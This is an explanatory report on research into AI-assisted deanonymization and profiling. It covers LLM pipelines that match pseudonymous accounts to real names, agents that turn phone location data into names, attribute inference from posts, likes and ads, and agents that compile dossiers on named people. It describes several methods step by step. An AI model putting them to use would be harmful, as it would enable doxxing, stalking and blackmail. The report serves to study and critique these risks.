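### Matching ordinary text

Lermen and colleagues tested this on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. They tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles, which show real names, to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 active Hacker News users. They could check the matches because these people had linked to their LinkedIn profiles from their Hacker News biographies. Before the test, they had a language model remove the links, names and other direct identifiers.

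The method has four stages:

1. **Extract.** A language model reads what an account has posted and writes a short biography from it, covering things like jobs, places and interests. It also summarises each LinkedIn profile.
2. **Search.** Software turns each biography into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then picks the 100 Hacker News accounts closest to each LinkedIn profile.
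3. **Reason.** A cheap model chooses the likeliest of the 100, or none of them. If it chooses one, a stronger model compares that pair in detail.
4. **Calibrate.** The stronger model also gives a confidence score, and the attacker keeps only the matches above a chosen score, trading recall for precision.

For comparison, Lermen and colleagues adapted the Netflix attack to 332 career details, such as employers and programming languages.

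| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix attack | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four stages | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Most of the gain at 99% precision comes from the reasoning stage. Matching on similar numbers works well for producing a shortlist, but poorly for judging whether the top name is right. The 45.1% is a rough figure, because a separate test in the same paper, also with 89,000 candidates, gave 33.0%.

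The Netflix attack was built for ratings rather than careers, so its 0.1% is easy to beat. Lermen and colleagues therefore ran another test on film discussions on the forum site Reddit, giving both methods the same list of films and estimated ratings. They split each user's posts between a large film forum and several smaller ones, then tried to match the two sets. At 99% precision, the new method found 2.8% of users and the old one found none. At 90% precision, the share the new method found rose from 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both places to 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

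The researchers also tried a much simpler method. They gave an AI agent a summary of a Hacker News account and let it search the web for the owner. It correctly named 226 of 338 people (67% recall) and named the wrong person 25 times (90% precision). In nearly all the other cases it gave no name. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The agent did worse on people who discuss software careers on Reddit, identifying 9 of 36, probably because many of their posts were generic once the researchers had removed the direct identifiers.

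Lermen and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their test accounts. Someone who links a Hacker News account to a LinkedIn profile isn't trying to hide, and probably writes more freely about work than someone who is. The two halves of each Reddit account are too alike, because one person wrote both under one name. Recall in practice is therefore probably lower. The models may also have seen some of these posts in training, though longer reasoning improved the results, which memorization alone would not explain.

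### More candidates

In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell as the number of candidates grew, from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 63.2% with 10,000 and 55.2% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues fitted a straight line to their results for all pool sizes, from 10 candidates upwards, and it falls by about nine percentage points for each tenfold increase. They extended the line to get estimates of about 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million.

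The second of these estimates deserves little trust. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, show that success can look steady in small pools and then collapse. For example, if a technique identifies 99% of people in a pool of 100 and 80% in a pool of 1,000, a straight line through those results predicts 61% for 10,000 people, but their model predicts only 21%. Across 476 real and simulated cases, the model was typically about five points off for pools ten times larger, while such straight lines often missed badly. They measured success without letting the technique decline to answer, so their curve can't simply replace the one for LinkedIn. But 100 million is more than a thousand times the largest pool that Lermen and colleagues tested.

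How fast success falls also depends on the type of data. *Expanding the attack surface* reports a slow decline for location and grocery shopping records. Rocher and colleagues say that methods using photographs or locations have worked on large populations, while methods using writing style have not. Lermen and colleagues rely mainly on what people say about themselves rather than their writing style, so their method may be closer to those using photographs or locations.

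An attacker can often narrow the pool of candidates before comparing any records. *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data* gives figures for the Pittsburgh area, which has about 865,000 adults aged 20 to 49. Only 70,000 of them are women aged 25 to 29, and 6,500 of those women are Black. An attacker who knows that the person is a Black woman aged 25 to 29 could rule out more than 99% of the 865,000.

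### When the right person isn't there

Every target in the LinkedIn test had an account among the candidates, but real targets often don't. A man who searches a gambling forum for his business partner may be looking for an account that never existed, in which case any match he finds is someone else's account.

Lermen and colleagues defend their precision figures by arguing that a careful attacker should make no more wrong guesses about ordinary profiles than about their test profiles. Even if that is true, precision can fall a long way, because it also depends on how many right answers there are to find. They give the formula themselves:

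*precision* = *πT* / (*πT* + *πF* + (1 − *π*)*U*)

Here *π* is the share of targets who have a true match in the pool. *T* is the share of those targets whom the method matches to the right person, and *F* is the share it matches to the wrong person. *U* is the share of targets without a true match whom the method matches to someone.

Take an invented tool with *T* at 50% and both *F* and *U* at 2%, and run it on 10,000 targets.

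| Targets with a true match | Correct names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5,000 | 200 | 96% |
| 50% | 2,500 | 200 | 93% |
| 10% | 500 | 200 | 71% |
| 1% | 50 | 200 | 20% |

The tool makes the same 200 mistakes in every row, but in the last row four out of five matches are wrong. An employer or blackmailer who relied on those matches would mostly be accusing the wrong people. Users couldn't tell this from the output because they wouldn't know which row described their case.

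An attacker can reduce errors by accepting only the most confident matches. Lermen and colleagues estimate from their Reddit data that a version of their method would still find about 9% of the matchable users at 90% precision, even if only one target in 10,000 had a match. Their test was too small to support this. To reach that precision, the method could wrongly name someone for only about one in a million unmatched targets, and they tested it on 5,000. Even if it made no mistakes on those 5,000, its true error rate could be several hundred per million. They acknowledge that the estimates become unstable when matches are rare.

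### The scientists in Anthropic's interviews

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, including 125 with scientists. An AI system conducted the interviews, and Anthropic removed some identifying details before publication. Each scientist described a recent research project, often at length.

Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used a language model to pick out the 24 scientists who mentioned published work, then had an AI agent search the web for their publications. The agent found publications for six of them. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. Li checked the matches by hand against details such as methods, timelines and team composition. A paper with five authors leaves five people who could be the interviewee, but some of the six had described a thesis or dissertation, which has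 one author.

The interviews contained things that some scientists might not want colleagues to read, including doubts about their own technical skills, criticism of collaborators, and uses of AI that a journal or university might forbid. Li alerted Anthropic the day after the release and suggested taking the data down, at least temporarily. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to publication of the raw transcripts and had been warned to leave out identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called its redactions "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". That is a reasonable answer if participants understood how easily a description of their project could identify them, but Li points out that the full consent process isn't public. The script for a different group, the general workforce, included a promise that nothing people said would be "personally attributed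 to you".

Lermen and colleagues then tried to identify 33 of the scientists. Their agent named 11. They rejected two of the names because the interviews contradicted the person's academic record, and judged the other nine to be right. Those nine are 27% of the scientists they tried to identify and 7% of all 125. Neither team could check its answers against a list of the actual participants.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) ran a small model on all 1,250 interviews. The first pass produced 124 confident answers, but 60 of them pointed to Anthropic's dataset itself and three to businesses. They repeated the searches and kept only people who turned up in at least three of four runs, which left 43 matches, or 3.4% of the interviews. Repetition removes lucky guesses, but some of these matches could still be wrong because a model can repeat the same mistake across runs.

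To get a test with known answers, Wen and Li had a model write 822 imitation interviews using the public details of real people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit under their own names. Human readers couldn't tell the imitations from real interviews. The best five set-ups identified 47% to 48% of the people, with an answer counted as correct if any of the names offered was right. Among names the model had marked as high confidence, precision was 89% to 97% for the six strongest set-ups.

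These people all have a visible public life and could in principle be found, so the 48% doesn't apply to the general public. Results also varied widely by occupation. Counting only confident answers, the models found on average 51% of professors but 6% of actors. A professor's university, subject and publications are all indexed and together usually match only one person, whereas an actor shares each film credit with the rest of the cast.

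Finding the right page was the hard part. Once the person's name had appeared in the search results, the models identified them correctly 91% of the time. When the models still chose someone else, they usually named a specific, unrelated person.

### From a phone's movements to a name

Thees and colleagues tested whether an agent could do the same with the location histories that data brokers sell. They recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland and simulated three weeks of phone data for each. They used each volunteer's real home and, if the volunteer had one, real workplace, but invented the leisure stops. They modelled the errors and gaps on a real broker's file.

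The agent first looked for where the phone was at night, probably the person's home, and where it was on weekdays, probably their workplace. It converted both locations to addresses and checked the Swiss register of buildings to see how many households lived at the home address. It could continue if the home was a detached house, but a large block of flats could end the search. It then looked for residents in public directories and registers, and checked the most likely one against employers' websites and social media.

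Before scoring the results, Thees and colleagues searched the web by hand and concluded that 25 of the 43 volunteers could be fully identified from public sources. The agent named 18 of those 25 (72%), or 42% of all 43. It took 17 minutes and cost $2.24 per person on average. They compare this success rate with a 2007 study in which the computer scientist John Krumm used GPS traces and an online phone directory to name about 5% of 172 drivers.

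The agent gave 19 names, and 18 were correct. It stopped without naming anyone in 14 of the 16 cases where Thees and colleagues had found no way to identify even the household. So it handled missing matches well here, though with only 19 names its true precision could plausibly be anywhere between about 75% and 99%. Even when it failed, it sometimes came close to identifying the volunteer. In two of the seven cases it missed, it had the right household and therefore the surname, and in two more it had found the right name but judged the evidence too weak.

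Switzerland may have made the task easier, since 19 of the volunteers were listed in a public residential register and the country's building register is unusually helpful. Thees and colleagues ran each case only once, and real location data can be noisier than theirs. But real location data also contains people's actual visits to clubs, restaurants and clinics. An agent could use some of these visits to confirm a name, and whoever bought the data would then know where that person had been.

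## Inferring facts that nobody wrote down

An investigator may know whose traces they have but find that none of them states the fact they want. "Tern44" wrote openly about a clinic, but if the account had only discussed running, night buses and bad sleep, anyone curious about Anna Weller's gambling would have had to guess. Researchers call such guessing attribute inference, which means predicting a fact about a person, such as an illness or a political opinion, from other data about them. It also works on pseudonymous accounts, since a swindler can exploit a good guess about someone without knowing their name.

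### From traces to a probability

Most attribute inference is statistical. A model compares a person's traces with patterns learned from other people whose traits are known, and estimates the probability that this person has a given trait.

Suppose that 2% of people have a gambling problem. Of those who do, 6% follow a certain energy drink online, compared with 2% of everyone else. Problem gamblers are three times as likely to follow the drink, so following it triples the odds that someone has a gambling problem, from 2:98 to 6:98. That is still a probability of only 5.8%. But most people leave many clues, and each additional clue that is equally strong and independent of the others triples the odds again.

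| Clues | Odds | Probability of a gambling problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 to 98 | 2% |
| 1 | 6 to 98 | 5.8% |
| 2 | 18 to 98 | 15.5% |
| 3 | 54 to 98 | 35.5% |
| 4 | 162 to 98 | 62.3% |

None of these clues is about gambling. The table overstates their combined strength, though, because real clues overlap. People who follow one energy drink often follow another, so the second clue adds little.

### Facebook likes

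In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel predicted private traits from Facebook likes, which were then public by default. Their 58,466 American volunteers had liked an average of 170 things each, including musicians, restaurants and websites.

The researchers started with a table that had a row for each person, a column for each of 55,814 likes, and a 1 wherever a person had liked the thing. Software condensed the columns into 100 components, which are patterns of likes that tend to occur together. This takes care of much of the overlap between clues. For a yes-or-no trait, the probability is then

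*P* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*a* + *b*<sub>1</sub>*c*<sub>1</sub> + … + *b*<sub>100</sub>*c*<sub>100</sub>)</sup>)

where the *c*s are the person's scores on the components, the *b*s are weights and *a* is a constant. Kosinski and colleagues calculated the weights from nine tenths of the volunteers, tested the formula on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had tested everyone. For a few traits with less data, including sexual orientation, they used only 30 components.

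The results are AUC (area under the curve) scores, which measure how well the model distinguishes between two groups. For gay and straight men, the AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen gay man a higher probability of being gay than a randomly chosen straight man. Guessing would score 50%.

| Groups to tell apart | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black and white Americans | 95% |
| Men and women | 93% |
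| Gay and straight men | 88% |
| Democrats and Republicans | 85% |
| Christians and Muslims | 82% |
| Lesbian and straight women | 75% |
| People whose parents did or did not separate before they were 21 | 60% |

Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked anything explicitly gay. The model relied mostly on likes for popular things that gave a weak hint, such as Britney Spears or the television series *Desperate Housewives*. Some links made no obvious sense. Liking curly fries, for example, was among the best predictors of high intelligence. A user who avoided every obviously revealing page could therefore still give herself away, and she would not know which likes to remove.

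Kosinski and colleagues checked their predictions of sexual orientation against a profile field in which users stated which sex they were interested in. A gay man who claimed to be interested in women counted as straight, so the study's figure can't show how well the method finds people who hide their orientation.

Kosinski and Wang write in *Author Note*, a commentary on a later study, that Facebook stopped showing likes publicly within weeks of the paper. Likes were one source among many. *Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices*, a survey of research, lists similar work that inferred age and gender from 71,000 blogs, and race, education and income from the browsing histories of 250,000 people.

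### Deduction from clues

A reader with enough general knowledge can also infer a fact from a single remark, without data on thousands of other people. For example, someone who mentions hurrying home from school to watch the first run of a television series was a child or teenager when it aired.

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", a right turn made from the left-hand lane that is particularly common in Melbourne. From that one comment, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest language model, correctly identified the writer's city. Models can also draw inferences from dialect. In an example from *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model concluded from the words "Huhu" and "Waley" in a mother's tweet that she was probably Filipino,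 even though software had already masked her child's name and a song title.

Deduction and statistical prediction go wrong in different ways. A deduction fails when it starts from a false assumption, such as that the commuter lived in Melbourne when he or she was only there for a month. In an earlier version of their paper, Du and colleagues mention a user who might talk about Seattle like a local without ever having lived there. Anyone can still read the comment and judge whether the conclusion follows, which isn't possible with a prediction from curly fries. Such a prediction can be sound on average and still be wrong about a particular person.

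Language models can infer facts about people that nobody wrote down. Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 a few facts from American census records and asked it to predict others. Without training for the task, GPT-4 predicted place of birth, income and sex almost as well as software trained on about 100,000 such records.

### Reading Reddit

In their main experiment, Staab and colleagues tested nine language models on 520 Reddit users, who had written 5,814 comments between 2012 and early 2016. The models had to guess up to eight attributes of each user. GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was correct 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three guesses was correct 95.2% of the time.

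| Attribute | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% |
| Location | 86.2% |
| Age | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 71.6% |
| Education | 67.8% |
| Income | 62.5% |

Two of the researchers needed a week, or 112 working hours, to profile the same users by hand, which would have cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20, or less than four cents per user.

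However, the "correct" answers were mostly guesses by two researchers, who read the comments, could look things up online, and wrote down what they believed about each person. Nobody asked the Reddit users. The 85.5% therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with the researchers. If a user had lied about her age and both the researchers and GPT-4 had believed her, GPT-4's answer would have counted as correct.

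The test also left out most of the attributes the researchers couldn't work out. They chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal details and dropped any answer they were not fairly sure of, which left 1,066 answers, or about two of the eight attributes per user. GPT-4 might have done much worse on the other six, where the comments probably gave few clues.

Another of their tests avoids this problem. They gave GPT-4 the tweets of 1,900 people whose gender was recorded in a dataset, and it guessed the gender of 90.2% of them correctly. The best purpose-built program in a 2018 competition had reached 82.2% on a similar set. So GPT-4 can infer at least gender from what people write, though gender is one of the easiest things to guess and seldom a secret.

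Staab and colleagues also simulated a friendly chatbot that steers users towards revealing their age, sex and home town. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, who were instructed not to reveal these facts. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot still guessed right 59% of the time. Real people might be more careful than the simulated users, or much less careful.

### Profiling whole histories

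Staab's models were asked for eight specific personal details, whereas AutoProfiler, a program by Du and colleagues, collects anything personal it can find. It uses four AI agents. One plans, one fetches a user's posts in batches of ten, one extracts personal details, and one merges the new details with the old and resolves contradictions. They continue until no posts are left.

Du and colleagues ran it on 250 very active Reddit users, who had written about 857 posts and comments each. It produced an average of 86 facts per user. More than half were sensitive but didn't identify anyone, such as health problems, family conflicts and secrets. Some came from remarks about other subjects. In an example the researchers altered for privacy, one user said that at 6 feet 5 inches he would fit poorly in a small sports car, and mentioned his father's early death while consoling someone else.

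The program took about 30 seconds and $0.59 to profile each person from their Twitter account. Du and colleagues estimate that a human profiler would take about an hour and cost 50 times as much.

They checked 1,000 of the Reddit facts by hand. The program had rated over 98% of these 4 or 5 out of 5 for confidence, and the researchers agreed with every one of those. This shows that the program rarely made up facts the posts didn't support, but not that the facts were true, because the researchers had no true answers to compare them with. For a better test, they compared inferred profiles of academics and doctoral students on Twitter with those people's own web pages. About 90% of the inferred facts were right, but academics publish far more about themselves than most people do.

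Du and colleagues also noticed that Reddit users who revealed sensitive information tended to give fewer identifying details, while those who were easy to identify wrote about safer subjects. Many people evidently take some care, so the accounts that would do the most damage if matched to a name are harder to match.

In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) asked which posts reveal a person's traits. Their program turns a user's history into a network of jobs, places, habits and relationships, and links every item to the post it came from, so it can cite the posts behind each trait it predicts. They compared it with AutoProfiler and with Staab's simple method of giving a model all the text at once, using the same language model for all three.

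| | SynthPAI: invented people, eight attributes | PANDORA: real Reddit users, age and sex only |
|---|---|---|
| Staab's simple method | 88.7% | 92.1% |
| AutoProfiler | 88.3% | 57.0% |
| GraphProfiler | 86.7% | 84.6% |

PANDORA is the more informative test because its 208 users had stated their own age and sex in labels next to their usernames, and Khan and colleagues removed comments that gave the answer outright. AutoProfiler scored badly there mainly because it failed to finish profiling 64 of the users, most of whom had very long histories. The scoring was generous in places, accepting an age range that included the right age or a correct but less exact location.

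The simplest method did best in both tests. But Du and colleagues found that AutoProfiler beat the simplest method on all eight SynthPAI attributes with each of six language models, so it is unclear how much the elaborate division of labour helps. Even the simple method got most answers right in both papers, so someone who wants to profile an account probably needs only its posts and a good model, not special software.

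GraphProfiler's main contribution is identifying the posts behind each prediction. On PANDORA, it typically traced a prediction to about 3% of a user's posts, or 13 or 14 posts for someone with 450. A model that saw only the cited posts got the trait right 51.9% of the time, compared with 7.5% when it saw the same number of random posts. A few comments therefore reveal much, though clearly not all, of what a long history does.

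### Advertisements

The traces described so far were things people had written or clicked on. *When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2025) used only the ads that Facebook showed people. In 2022 Facebook's owner, Meta, stopped letting advertisers target people by sensitive categories such as religion or political belief. But its software still learns who responds to which ads, so the ads each user sees depend partly on who they are. The lead author, Baiyu Chen, said in UNSW's *Think online ads are harmless?* (2026) that "the ads a person sees are not random".

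The data came from 891 Australian volunteers who had installed a browser plug-in and filled in a questionnaire about themselves. The plug-in recorded 435,314 advertisements between 2021 and 2023. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model described each advertisement, summarised what those in each browsing session suggested about the user, and then used all of that user's summaries to guess their questionnaire answers. Chen and colleagues checked the guesses against the volunteers' own answers and compared them with random guesses drawn in proportion to Australian national figures.

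| Trait | Gemini | Random guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 76.4% | 49.9% |
| Employment | 62.5% | 46.9% |
| Education | 44.4% | 26.6% |
| Preferred party | 41.6% | 19.9% |
| Age, in seven brackets | 40.8% | 14.9% |
| Income, in twelve brackets | 9.0% | 8.3% |

These results are weaker than they look, because the volunteers were unlike Australians in general. Always guessing the gender that is more common nationally was right for only 36.5% of them. Always guessing the other gender would have been right for 63.5%, without looking at any advertisements, and Gemini's 76.4% is a much smaller gain over that than over 36.5%. Similarly, guessing that everyone worked full-time would have scored 56.7% on employment. The age result is stronger, since the average guess was less than one bracket off.

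From a single session of 3 to 50 advertisements, Gemini got the gender right just 59% of the time, although Chen and colleagues argue that a spy need only watch briefly. Newer models did better on a sample of 100 sessions, where GPT-5 reached 76% and six human judges averaged 74%. The models were also about 50 times faster than the judges and 200 times cheaper.

The most likely way to spy on someone would be through a browser extension, such as an ad blocker or coupon finder, that already has permission to read web pages and could collect the advertisements unnoticed. For now, the extension's operator would learn more from the pages themselves, although Chen and colleagues think that collecting whole pages is more likely to alert the people who review extensions.

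### What friends and relatives reveal

A model can also fill in what one person left blank from what her friends wrote, because friends tend to resemble one another in age, politics, religion and much else. *Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices* cites several studies that inferred sensitive attributes from people's social links and group memberships. Kosinski and colleagues mention earlier work in which a person's position in a Facebook friendship network helped predict sexual orientation.

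Suppose that 2% of people have a certain trait. On average, 10% of their friends have it too, compared with 2% of everyone else's friends. A woman who says nothing about herself has 50 friends, five of whom are open about having the trait. If each friend counts as separate evidence, the probability that she has it rises from 2% to about 58%. But friends come in clusters. If all five sing in the same choir, which she joined for the music, the true probability is much lower.

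She can do very little about this, because her silence protects her less as her friends write more openly. A group's membership list can expose someone even more directly. If a support group for the partners of alcoholics shows its list of members, anyone who sees it can infer that each member's partner is probably an alcoholic, even if that partner has never used the site.

Relatives can reveal facts about a person that follow from biology or family history. Huntington's disease is a fatal genetic brain disorder, and each child of a parent who has it has a 50% risk of inheriting it. If a man names the disease when raising money online for his father's care, his sister's employer can learn that she is at risk, even if she has chosen not to find out whether she inherited it.

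### Rare traits

The most embarrassing facts about people are often rare, and even a good test for a rare trait is unreliable. A test's sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of people with the trait whom it flags. Its specificity is the share of people without the trait whom it does not flag.

Suppose a test for problem gambling has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 2% of the 10,000 people tested have the problem. The test would flag 180 of the 200 problem gamblers and 980 of the other 9,800 people. Only 180 of the 1,160 people flagged, or about 15.5%, would be problem gamblers.

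Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, give the general formula:

*precision* = *pα* / (*pα* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *β*))

Here *p* is the share of people with the trait, *α* is the sensitivity and *β* is the specificity. Precision falls when fewer people have the trait, just as it falls in matching accounts to names when there are fewer true matches.

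| Share of people with the trait | Correct positives per 10,000 people | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 800 | 69% |
| 2% | 180 | 980 | 15.5% |
| 0.5% | 45 | 995 | 4.3% |

If 2% of people have a trait, the specificity would need to exceed 98% for most positive findings to be right. Staab's 85.5% is little help in estimating specificity for such a trait, since every user has an age and a place of birth, and most of the attributes have only a few common values.

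Investigators can improve their chances by starting with a group in which the problem is more common. If a fifth of a casino's regular customers have a gambling problem, about 69% of those flagged by the same test will have one. Investigators can also combine the test result with other evidence, such as Weller's missing seven weeks. A weak inference is therefore most useful to someone who already has a reason to suspect a particular person, while using it to search a whole town would mainly produce false accusations.

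### The dispute over faces

People easily misread the accuracy figures from a widely reported study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski. Wang and Kosinski trained a program to tell gay from straight faces, using 35,326 photographs from an American dating site, about half of them of gay people. The program reached 81% for men and 71% for women with one photograph per person, and 91% and 83% with five.

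These figures are AUCs, like the results for Facebook likes, so they don't mean that the program classified 91% of men correctly. In Kosinski and Wang's illustration, the program ranks 1,000 men, 70 of whom are gay, by their estimated likelihood of being gay.

| Men flagged, highest scores first | Gay men among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 90% | 13% |
| 30 | 23 | 77% | 33% |
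| 100 | 47 | 47% | 67% |

Someone who wanted to find most of the gay men would thus accuse more straight men than gay ones. Critics also objected that calling everybody straight would be right 93% of the time. Kosinski and Wang accept the arithmetic but point out that such a rule would never identify a gay man, and that picking men at random would find only seven in every 100. They are right, because a list of ten names, nine of them correct, is dangerous in a persecutor's hands, whatever the overall accuracy of the method that produced it.

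But that list depends on the program working as well on other people as on the dating site's users. Gelman and colleagues doubt this, because those users had identified themselves as gay, wanted others to know it, and may have chosen their pictures accordingly. Kosinski and Wang reply that the program did similarly well on photographs of gay men from Facebook. But those men had also stated their interest in men, and had liked at least two pages such as "I love being gay". Neither test included people who were hiding their orientation, whom such a tool would endanger most.

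To explain the program's results, Wang and Kosinski suggested that hormones before birth affect both the shape of the face and sexual orientation. *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, an essay by critics, points to more superficial differences, such as the eyeshadow that the average straight woman in the sample seems to be wearing. If the essay is right, people could change some of what gives them away, and the program might fail in countries where fashions differ.

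Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, repeated the experiment with 20,910 new photographs from dating sites, not limited to white Americans. The scores were 68% for men and 77% for women. When Leuner blurred the pictures until little was left except the main colours of the face and background, a program still scored 63% and 72%, which bone structure can hardly explain. Adding glasses or make-up, however, didn't change the programs' predictions, though Leuner tried this only on a few portraits that critics had staged of themselves.

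There are also doubts about the original data. *Gayface Data Replicability Problems* (2024), by the statistician Andrew Gelman, relays an anonymous complaint that a new analysis of the posted files gave AUCs below 57%. Gelman had not checked this himself, and the posted data included deliberate noise to protect the people in it. Even if the complaint is justified, Leuner still found some signal in a separate set of photographs. The evidence supports a moderate ability to sort the dating pictures of openly gay and straight people, far less than the headlines suggested.

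### When the guess is wrong

A wrong inference can harm someone as much as a correct one, because other people act on what they believe. Kosinski and colleagues mention an American retailer that used shopping records to predict which customers were pregnant and sent them suitable offers. If such an offer reaches an unmarried woman whose family would punish her for being pregnant, she is in danger whether or not she is pregnant. According to Leuner, at least eight countries had the death penalty for homosexual acts at the time of the study. A government that trusted software to identify gay men would also punish the straight men it misidentified.

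Someone without the trait, unlike someone who has it, has no reason to expect the accusation and often no way to disprove it. No document can show that Weller never gambled. If an employer drops her from a shortlist because of a score without telling her, she won't know there is anything to deny.

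## AI agents that investigate a named person

A dossier agent is an AI system that searches for damaging information about a named person, follows up what it finds and writes a report, with little human help. Employers, jealous partners and blackmailers usually know whom they want to investigate, and will take anything damaging, whether it comes from a court file, a forum or a relative's photo album. The agent that Lermen and colleagues built started from a pseudonymous account and looked for the owner's name. A dossier agent may also have to do this, since the embarrassing material is often in a pseudonymous account.

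### How the search works

The agent needs a name and at least one detail that rules out other people with the same name. If 60 women are named Anna Weller, adding "deputy head of a secondary school" probably narrows them to one. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) describes an early tool of this kind, which gathered material for personalized scam emails. When researchers gave the tool each test subject's affiliation and field of work, it easily found the right person, even when the name was common. The tool usually stopped after two to five web pages and wrote a short profile.

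Newer agents keep going, using each fact they accept to word the next search, and can continue after dozens of searches that lead nowhere. In Weller's case, an agent would search for her name and job and find the school's staff page, which mentions a sabbatical in spring 2019. It would then try to find out where she was that spring. Another search for her name would turn up a race 300 kilometres from home, so the agent would guess that she was staying near the coast and look for a second source. Her sister's album, with its caption about seven weeks, would support the guess.

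Chen and colleagues explain each step of this loop for their agent, IcebergExplorer. A language model writes the search queries, then scores each result from its short preview on how closely it seems to concern the target, how much it adds to what the agent has already found, and how likely the page is to lead to more. The agent opens only the pages with a high enough total score, because a whole page takes much more processing than a preview. It then checks again that the page concerns the right person and compares the contents with its list of facts, adding, updating or deleting entries as needed. It also examines photographs for readable text, clues to the location and other people.

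At the end of each round, the model looks for gaps in the list. If the target has a computer science degree, for example, it may suggest looking for published code. Every request includes the starting name and employer, so that pages about a namesake can't gradually shift the search to that person.

Checking a guess against a second source improves accuracy only if the two sources are independent. Suppose the agent is 80% sure that Weller now lives on a certain street, and a second source lists her there. If that source had a 90% chance of listing the street if she lived there and a 10% chance if she didn't, the odds rise from 4:1 to 36:1, or a probability of 97%. But if the second source copied the address from the first, it would list the street either way, and the probability should stay at 80%. People-search sites often resell each other's reports, so an agent could find the same mistake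 on three sites and treat it as well confirmed.

### Against professional investigators

In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that compiles dossiers, with consenting volunteers as its subjects. The agent could use only sources that anyone can query online, some of them for a fee, and had no access to closed government or company systems. Antipov (2026), in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, lists the sources as social networks, public registers, photographs and commercial databases, including services that search old leaks.

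For the first test, the researchers hired three experienced private investigators, who charged an average of $72 an hour. The investigators and the agent had to answer the same 88 questions about seven volunteers, on topics such as family ties, relationships and where they lived. The investigators could use their usual tools, paid databases and AI services, and spent about four hours on each investigation.

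| | Average cost per person | Questions answered correctly | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators | $284 | 55% | $41 |
| Agent, matching the investigators | $16 | 55% | $2.30 |
| Agent, after further searching | $70 | 78% | $7.10 |

The last column assumes that each volunteer had an equal share of the questions, about 12.6. The agent's later answers cost more than its first ones. Going from 55% to 78% correct cost another $54 per person for about three more correct answers, or about $19 each, still less than half the average cost of the investigators' answers. According to Antipov, the agent also answered 15 questions that none of the three investigators could.

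The test put the investigators at a disadvantage, because they can normally talk to neighbours and former colleagues, visit an address, and use offline sources. With more time, they would presumably have answered more questions, as the agent did with a larger budget. The fairest comparison is therefore at equal scores, where the agent cost about an eighteenth as much. But the investigators could use AI, so people working without it might have scored below 55%.

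The sample of seven volunteers is also very small. Questions about the same person tend to be similarly easy or hard, depending on how much that person and their relatives have put online, so a different seven could have given quite different results. The eighteenfold saving is a rough figure. But even if the agent were only five times cheaper, the work would cost $57 instead of $284, which many more people could afford.

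### What the volunteers read about themselves

In their larger study, Paleka and colleagues had the agent write dossiers on about 140 volunteers. The average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs, and cost around $100. The 89 volunteers who read theirs in full and answered questions about it rated its accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average. About 80% of them saw at least one fact they thought was extremely hard to find, and the median volunteer counted 11 surprising findings.

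One dossier gave overlapping dates for a volunteer's relationships with a former partner and a current one. The volunteer confirmed that this "reveals infidelity I thought was well hidden". The agent only had to put the two timelines together, so no source needed to mention an affair.

The agent worked out another volunteer's home address from the family's email domain, which consisted of an abbreviated street name and a house number. The volunteer believed the address wasn't recorded anywhere online. A third was surprised to see a link to their father, a colonel, because neither had ever written publicly about the connection. A fourth read about their father's disappearance, which most of their friends didn't know about. The agent also identified the owners of anonymous profiles, reconstructed people's travels, and in one case reported that a relative had been in a psychiatric institution.

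Some of these discoveries required more than web searches. For example, the agent guessed the addresses of unlisted parts of websites and inferred people's time zones from the time stamps on their programming work. A skilled investigator could do both, but would be unlikely to do so for an ordinary client.

The volunteers' median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to produce something comparable, and 12% doubted that any specialist could do it. At $72 an hour, 30 hours would cost $2,160, more than 20 times the price of the dossier. This comparison is weaker than the one with the investigators, because nobody did the 30 hours of work. Most people have never investigated anyone, and they may overestimate how hard it is to find facts they believed they had hidden. Still, 30 hours for 12,800 words is over 400 words of researched text an hour, so the estimate doesn't look wildly high.

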